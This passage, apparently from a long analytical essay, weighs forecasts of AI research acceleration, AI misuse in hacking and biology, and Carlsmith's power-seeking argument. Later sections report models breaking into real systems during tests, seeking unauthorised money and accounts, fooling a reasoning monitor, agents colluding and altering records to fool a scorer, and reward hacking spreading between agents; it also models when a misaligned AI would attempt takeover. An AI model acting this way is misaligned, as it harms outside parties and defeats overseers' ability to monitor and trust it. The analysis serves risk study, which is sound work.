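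Next she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to software research. If the pace of research is proportional to the product of their square roots, speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 through labour alone requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9. This step assumes that computing power for experiments did not also start growing faster.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic hires people at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. After several months of this, she raises her estimate to about ten, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

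A tenfold labour speed-up in this sense means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking to one another. This is different from having ten times as many staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

Her first two steps depend heavily on the size of the AI contribution. The table below uses the same growth rates and square-root formula, and does not yet adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

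| Assumption about the acceleration | Overall pace due to AI | Software pace | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's low case of 1.3, 80% due to AI | 1.24 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Measured 1.9, half due to AI | 1.45 times | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| Measured 1.9, 80% due to AI | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| A full doubling due to AI | 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| METR's high case of 3, 80% due to AI | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 15 times |

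Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. Other estimates from 2026 are much lower, though most concern earlier models.

*My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold labour speed-up at Anthropic very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that researchers had become more than twice as productive. He gets a figure of 2.8 by taking the square root of the eightfold increase, but others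 at METR disagree with his assumptions.

People also judge their own speed poorly. In the early-2025 experiment that METR (2026) later followed up, AI tools made developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported working three times as fast at the median, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Staff who say "12 times" may mean speed on the tasks they hand to AI, but Cotra's argument depends on a speed-up of the whole job.

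A threefold labour speed-up would fit many of the other observations. By the same formulas, it would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.4, which is METR's estimate with all developers included. A tenfold speed-up is plausible if the 1.9 and 80% figures are both right, but it is inferred from them, and its agreement with staff reports adds only a little support.

### Who or what bought the extra speed

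Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computation for training, but computation for research experiments is a separate input. Allowing for an increase in experiment computation brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, which corresponds to the threefold row of the table or less.

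Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and no public figures show what it did. Anthropic dropped a check on how it divided its computing power that might have helped to settle whether the acceleration needed extra chips. If it did, AI labour alone was contributing less than METR supposed, and the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion would be weaker on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting computing power for research would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

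Davidson assumes METR's figures are accurate and examines what they imply for each link in the loop. Higher capability increases research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort increases capability. Each link's strength is the percentage increase in its output from a 1% increase in its input. The loop accelerates only if the three strengths multiply to more than 1.

He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because only about two years' worth of ordinary progress produced a very large increase in labour. METR's result is weaker evidence about the second link. It counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but a cap on progress at several times today's pace would not be visible yet. If AI did not cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor computing power for experiments grew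 faster, then each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would strengthen the third link.

Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". This seems a fair reading of the evidence. Tadepalli's point is the main reason not to draw a stronger conclusion, because if computing power for experiments did grow faster, that growth may explain part of what Davidson credits to the first and third links.

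### A one-off step, a compounding loop or a stall

Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound. AI progress that sped up researchers this year should speed them up more next year, which would bring better models sooner and speed up researchers again. If it does compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

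METR's figure alone doesn't show that anything is compounding, because a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would produce the same two years of progress in one year. To compare the possibilities, suppose, for example, that AI able to do all AI research is three years of progress away at the pace before October 2025.

| What happens to the pace from now on | Months until AI can do all AI research |
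|---|---|
| It doubles again with every two years' worth of progress | 11 |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 18 |
| It falls back to the old rate | 36 |
| Progress stalls first | never |

The compounding case would be hard to recognise at first. After six months it is only 23% ahead of a constant doubled pace, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. After a year it is 70% ahead, which would be clear evidence, but by then the AI systems in this example would already have taken over the research.

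Progress could return to its old rate if much of the acceleration came from a single advance, such as one unusually strong model that every team began to use at about the same time. Researchers would remain more productive, but ideas would get harder to find until the extra labour no longer raised the pace. The same effect led Cotra to raise her estimate to ten, from between four and nine. A single increase in labour speeds up progress only temporarily, so sustained acceleration requires labour to keep increasing.

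In the explosion argument, the progress curve before automation determines when, or whether, AI takes over the research, and r determines what happens afterward. If r on the available chips is well above 1, the verdicts are as follows.

| Curve before automation | Verdict on an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Continued exponential | holds |
| Logistic, ceiling well above full automation of research | holds with a changed date |
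| Logistic, ceiling below full automation of research | fails |
| Piecewise, slower after a break | holds with a changed date |
| Stalled | fails |

If r is below 1, the explosion fails on every curve, although automation could still bring some very fast progress before the doublings lengthened.

A slowdown before automation could also lower the estimate of r, depending on its cause. If progress slowed because investors stopped paying for more chips and staff, research effort would be growing more slowly, but each unit of it could be as productive as before. AI systems that later took over the research would face the same r. If progress slowed while effort kept growing at its old rate, new ideas would be getting harder to find more quickly than past data suggest, and r would be lower. The capability curve would look the same in both cases, so forecasters would need the companies' figures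 for research staff and for computing power used in experiments to tell them apart.

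## Misuse of AI in hacking and biology

Misuse requires much less capable AI than an intelligence explosion, which requires systems that can take over research. Some people would like to break into computer networks or start an epidemic, but most of them lack the skill. If a model supplies enough of that skill, more people can cause serious harm, even if the model never acts on its own and no better model is ever built.

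The misuse argument is a threshold claim. The level c is an amount of what researchers call uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the internet alone. The argument doesn't specify when or how fast models will reach c, so on the stalled curve the main question is whether today's models already provide that much uplift.

### How companies define the thresholds

AI companies' safety policies define capability levels and the protections a model needs once it reaches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading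 specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A model can cross one of these lines without anyone being sure of it. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, so companies rely on exams, exercises and expert opinion, and experts disagree. Of three chemistry experts who rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable colleague and the third gave it zero. The lines are also defined with words such as "significantly", which leave room for judgment. Anthropic admits that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1,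 and treats its recent models as if they do. In 2025 it likewise released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to its *System card* (2025).

The date when AI crosses such a threshold is therefore a range. It begins with the first model that a company can't rule out as dangerous and ends with the first one that someone shows to be dangerous. For help with known weapons, the range began in 2025 and hasn't ended.

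A developer can also change the threshold itself. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's higher threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but it also sounds harder to meet, so "not crossed" may not mean the same thing as it did under the old wording.

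### Safeguards separate capability from access

A dangerous ability does no harm if the people who would misuse it can't access it. Anthropic sells one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

Safeguards have gaps, and they also block legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A week later, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described 11 months in which the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The safeguards do catch some people. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists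 using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

A progress curve shows what the best models can do, but the misuse argument also depends on who can use them without restrictions.

### More software flaws, and the share that attackers use

Much of the AI capability for hacking already exists. Security researchers give each publicly recorded software flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

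Forecasts extrapolated from past counts of published software vulnerabilities (CVEs) were far too low. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported in July that the count was running 46% above the original forecast from FIRST, an association of security teams. FIRST had raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000, and the count passed that with months left in the year.

A software flaw matters most when attackers exploit it, and the figures on exploitation look less alarming. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. KIberblick still put the share at about 1.4% in November. Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The Next Web quotes Patrick Garrity,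 who wrote the report, as concluding that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

Attackers have not kept pace with the discovery of software flaws, but the number they exploit still grows if their share of the growing total holds steady. The Next Web reports that published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, while exploited flaws rose by 10%. If the share of published flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4% until mid-November, attackers had exploited about 1,400 by then, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025.

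The 2026 surge has probably also not had its full effect yet. VulnCheck found that by the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 480 (1%) of the flaws published that year. The other 400 or so flaws on its 2025 list must have been older, so attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication.

Google's researchers are more worried than Garrity. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Google evidently defines exploited flaws much more narrowly than VulnCheck does, so their totals aren't comparable, but both are rising. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers turning recently fixed flaws into working attacks more quickly, and think AI may be helping them.

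The speed of patching matters, and it has been getting worse. Tenable's summary of Verizon's yearly data breach report gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32. The average number of unpatched flaws equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each stays open. If the rate doubles and the time rises by a third, organisations have about 2.7 times as many known flaws open at any moment.

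### The PHP flaws and the December cryptography results

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in December. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported, but there was no sign of mass exploitation.

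The episode supports both sides. AI helped uncover a weakness in much of the web, which shows that the capability is real. But defenders had it first and could send out a fix, and five days later the feared wave of attacks had not come. If criminals had run the same audits, website owners would have learned of the flaws from the attacks.

AI's hacking ability extends beyond ordinary software to cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased models,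 had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography. They told the US government about the findings first and are keeping the methods secret. They had planned to switch to the new standards themselves in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

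Secrecy can't protect the older systems for long if others can repeat the work. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with similar models could too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones. However, a replacement was ready. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing to new ones. But new standards can't protect messages that somebody copied before the change.

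This evidence, together with the Claude and OpenAI models that entered real companies' systems during tests, makes it hard to argue that AI still lacks serious hacking ability. There is weaker support for the second half of the misuse claim, that a wider group of people is already using AI to do serious harm. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for cheaper and more sophisticated attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning was a forecast, and some of the signatories sell security products.

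### The trial with 153 novices

Biology has a more direct test of uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

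Participants could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
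| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion that the designers had assumed for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The difference in the first row is one person, which chance easily explains. In growing cells, the AI group succeeded more often and finished about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

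Too few people finished for the trial to show that AI doesn't help novices, although it is sometimes cited as proof of that. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubled odds would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, which many people would call substantial help.

Even modest help from AI could matter if many people attempt an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year each try something with a 0.1% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 raises that probability to 13%, and multiplying it by 2.6 raises it to 23%. The risk rises smoothly with the level of help, so the threshold a company picks doesn't mark a sudden jump in risk.

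The trial does show that a higher exam score isn't enough to establish that a model has crossed CB-1. The models in it already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, yet they barely changed how many novices finished. Participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and those who used AI more did no better on the cell-growing task. Some skills are evidently easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The same limitation applies to the virology exam on which Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and experts average 0.22.

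The trial also can't rule out a risk from later models. The best models now score 24 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5, the strongest model that participants had for more than a few days. Nobody has published a comparable trial with models from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because novices will learn to use AI better and developers will build tools around it. But the trial was easier than reality in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately.

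### Anthropic's verdicts on its latest models

Anthropic has to make these judgments without such a trial for every release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Those weaknesses included a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

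In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence, which is mixed. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

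Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance, and he complains that Anthropic doesn't say which higher score would have changed the verdict. The complaint seems fair, because without a stated threshold c, nobody outside the company can work out how close a model is, and no progress curve can show when a model will cross it. In an outside review, MCNAIR also notes that the Mythos 5.1 decision depends heavily on tests run by people. Such tests are slow to repeat, and new models now arrive every couple of months.

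### What would happen if progress stalled

Even on the stalled curve, access to frontier models keeps spreading. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and remove their safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the frontier stopped moving, they would probably catch up, unless whatever stopped the closed models stopped them too. Restrictions like those on Mythos would then protect much less, because people could get similar abilities from open-weight models.

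Defenders would gain time too. The August open letter speaks of a "defenders' window" for repairing weaknesses that have built up over years, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). While models keep improving, each new one can find flaws that its predecessor missed. Suppose better models double the number of findable flaws every D months, and defenders halve it every H months. After t months the number has changed by a factor of

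2^(t/D − t/H),

so it shrinks only if H is shorter than D. In a stall there are no better models, D is infinite, and the number falls however slowly defenders work.

A slowdown can therefore change whether attackers or defenders win, as well as when. With D at 8 months and H at 12, the number of findable flaws doubles every two years. At half speed, D becomes 16 months and the number of findable flaws halves every four years. This calculation assumes H is fixed, although better models would also help defenders write and test fixes.

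Together, the two effects make the risk rise and then fall. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The share of would-be attackers with unrestricted access to today's best AI abilities grows from 10% to 100% over nine months, as open-weight models catch up. Defenders halve the remaining weaknesses every year in hacking and every five years in biology. A risk of 100 means that all would-be attackers have this access and there are no new defences.

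| Time since the stall | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 49 | 65 |
| 9 months | 59 | 90 |
| 2 years | 25 | 76 |
| 5 years | 3 | 50 |

The risk from misuse peaks at nine months in both hacking and biology. It returns to its starting level after a little over three years in hacking and nearly 17 years in biology.

The gap reflects a real difference between the two fields. A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines within days. Hospitals and water plants, which often run old equipment, take much longer, and replacing cryptography takes years, but in both cases defenders know what to install. No comparable fix can be sent out for a new disease. Vaccines need trials and factories, and better ventilation or disease monitoring needs public money and building work. Companies that make DNA to order can tighten their checks on customers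 sooner, but this helps only if nearly all of them do it.

Applying the four curves to hacking and to Anthropic's two biology thresholds gives these verdicts.

| Curve | Hacking | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued exponential | holds | holds | holds |
| Logistic, ceiling above CB-2 | holds | holds | holds with a changed date |
| Logistic, ceiling below CB-2 | holds | holds | fails |
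| Piecewise, slower after a break | holds | holds | holds with a changed date |
| Stalled | holds, then fades | holds, fades slowly | fails |

The CB-1 column assumes that Anthropic's cautious classification is correct. If today's models give novices too little help, the claim about known weapons would appear to fail in a stall. Even then, the risk might only be delayed, because uplift depends on the user as well as the model. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Novices with more practice, or with software that guides them through a laboratory procedure, could get more help from the same model.

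## Misaligned AI that seeks power

A capable AI system with slightly wrong goals might try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal, and people might be unable to take that power back. Unlike the misuse argument, this argument does not assume that a person with bad intentions directs the system.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided this argument into six premises and gave each a probability. His argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people.

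### Six premises and their product

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Threshold or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | threshold and date |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | neither |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | neither |
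| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | neither |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | second, higher threshold |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | neither |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and asked readers to treat it as tentative. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave estimates from 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

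Only the first premise requires a forecast of AI progress. Dividing the product by that premise's 65% gives 7.9%, the chance of catastrophe if APS systems do become possible by 2070. The later premises must also come true by 2070, so systems that arrived in 2065 would have only five years to cause the catastrophe. But Carlsmith chose 2070 mainly because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long, and he writes that his main arguments don't depend on when the systems arrive.

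The argument has two capability thresholds. The lower, c1, is the APS level, at which power-seeking becomes worth worrying about. Carlsmith set it low on purpose, and he doubts that any single level is both necessary and sufficient for disaster. The higher, c2, is the level at which AI systems could overcome human resistance, so it depends partly on how strong that resistance is. By then, people would have better computer security and other AI systems to help them.

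By late 2026, 65% looks too low for the first premise. AI systems already carry out long tasks and find weaknesses in cryptography. They may still fall short of c1, which by Carlsmith's definition requires automating a powerful kind of work almost completely. OpenAI's agents, for example, fail at most of the longer tasks that its researchers delegate to them.

### Where the wrong goals would come from

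Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure. They don't directly choose the goals that produce the behaviour, and many goals could lead to the same high scores.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why some of those goals might be dangerous. A system that wanted influence would do well in training, because that is a good way to be given influence later. Many more possible goals lead to influence-seeking than match what developers intended. Christiano sees some hope in the fact that training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them. He doesn't know how often influence-seeking would arise, but finds it very plausible that it would arise by default.

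Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise reflects a similar uncertainty. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities and access. He is much less sure how hard it would be to meet this lower standard.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why anyone would deploy a system they had doubts about. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if they saw a good opportunity. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins using its own chimpanzees, and the pressure to let them out grows.

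The fourth premise is that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth is that this leads to the defeat of humanity. That much damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of defeating humanity. Carlsmith therefore gives the fifth premise only a 40% chance, even if the first four are true.

### What a sudden jump adds

Earlier versions of the argument relied more on speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a scenario in which one AI system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Yudkowsky has long argued that people will have to align a superhuman AI correctly on the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case to a general audience. According to Lawfare,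 the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The shape of the progress curve matters most for the third question.

The debate about "takeoff", the move from roughly today's AI to something far more powerful, often mixes up several claims. Carlsmith separates five: takeoff could be fast, it could break with past trends, it could leave one group far ahead, AI could drive it by speeding up AI research in a feedback loop, and a single system could improve itself. Any of these could happen without the others, and his argument assumes none of them.

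Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by today's standards. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times as fast as the world economy grows now.

The next table sorts the parts of the argument by how much they depend on rapid change.

| Sub-claim | Needs rapid change? | Why |
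|---|---|---|
| Developers get a single chance at alignment | mostly | With gradual progress they can practise on systems almost as capable |
| There will be few warning signs | partly | Less time passes between weak systems that fail visibly and strong ones, but strong systems could also hide their faults |
| One AI project dominates | mostly | A lead of a few months is worth more when capability doubles quickly |
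| Systems learn the wrong goals | no | Training rewards behaviour at any pace |
| Developers have incentives to deploy risky systems | no | Profit and rivalry exist at any pace, though a race makes them stronger |
| People can't reliably check work better than their own | no | The difficulty comes from the gap in ability, however long it took to open |

The third row can be quantified. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a company with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of 3.2. At half that rate of progress, the same lead is a factor of 1.8, and if a feedback loop cut the doubling time to one month, it would be a factor of 64.

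Yudkowsky rejects the first row. He argues that people can learn from failures only while AI systems are too weak to win, so however smooth progress is, their methods will have to work the first time they are used on systems strong enough to win. He is right that there must be a first time, but on a gradual path, developers would already have tested their methods on systems only slightly weaker. The main difference between those systems and the first ones strong enough to win would be their incentives.

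That change could be abrupt even if capability rose smoothly. Suppose an AI system's goals give its present position a value of 30, full control a value of 100 and a failed attempt a value of 0. The system does better by cooperating as long as its chance of success is below 30%. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, the system cooperates for 30 months, with no visible trend in its behaviour, and then tries to take control.

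In Christiano's account of a gradual takeoff, influence-seeking systems spend years being useful, and people give them more and more control over the economy, the police and the armed forces. Eventually society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack then causes some to fail, and others stop cooperating because cooperating no longer benefits them. He calls fast takeoff a risk factor, but adds, "I'm scared even if we have several years".

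Checking the systems' work would also get harder over those years. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world with very many AI systems, each of which has seen far more data about its own field than any person could. Today someone who deploys an AI system usually has to understand the task quite well, but he expects AI to take over that job too.

### Whether slow progress lets people fix the faults

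The obvious reply is that gradual progress gives people time to notice and correct problems. Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if misalignment is a real danger and progress is gradual, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that failed in frightening ways. There are precedents for such restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and scientists have largely left human cloning alone. This argument is one of Carlsmith's reasons for giving the fourth premise a probability of 65% rather than something higher.

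But he doubts that warnings would be enough. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what their overseers will notice, so the warnings could become rarer while the underlying fault remained. Some companies or governments might also understand the danger and carry on, as happened with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem when he wrote. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

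Extra time helps more when tests can reveal more of the faults. Suppose capability doubles five times between the first clear warning and c2. Suppose also that developers need six months for each round of finding faults, retraining the system and testing it again, and that each round removes half of the faults that tests can reveal.

| Doubling time | Rounds of correction | Faults left if tests can reveal all of them | Faults left if a fifth are hidden |
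|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 7.2 months | 6 | 1.6% | 21% |

Halving the pace removes seven eighths of the remaining faults in one case and less than a third in the other. Relying on slow progress for safety therefore means believing that developers can find most of the serious faults. Anyone who thinks slow progress hardly helps has to believe that a substantial share would stay hidden, or that developers would ignore what they found.

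### The break-ins during safety tests

There is now some evidence about both. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but the company's testing partner had mistakenly left the connection open. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

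Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it had no permission.

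Anthropic describes two faults, recklessness in pursuing a task and a bias towards reading evidence in ways that allowed the task to continue. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This falls well short of Carlsmith's fourth premise. Still, Mythos 5 tried to get money and accounts it had no right to use, because they would have helped with its task. The argument predicts this kind of behaviour, though here the behaviour served a goal people had set and ended with the test.

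The follow-up somewhat supports the view that developers can correct faults. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true. Anthropic also built monitors that reliably stop such behaviour as it happens.

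Other findings fit Carlsmith's doubts better. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. One of the incidents took place in January, and nobody found it until August. In those seven months, time horizons would nearly quadruple at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and almost double at half that speed. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation and the monitor also treated it as one. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

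Commercial incentives also contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in accepting legitimate limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, by no more than the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Nobody knowingly released a dangerous model, but Anthropic chose convenience over a small and uncertain safety benefit, which is a mild case of what the second and third premises describe.

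The open connection can't explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in another test, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. We also can't assume that the lack of coordination and concealment extends to other incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had cooperated during a test, and that some had altered their own records to fool an automated scorer, though not people.

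Anthropic calls the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots" and says that reliably aligning extremely powerful future models is an unsolved problem. The incidents show that present systems can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary task, but not whether a more capable system would develop lasting goals of its own or hide them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems, while developers mostly test one system at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether bad behaviour passes from one AI agent to another. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, he set programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

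| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose shared record held only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
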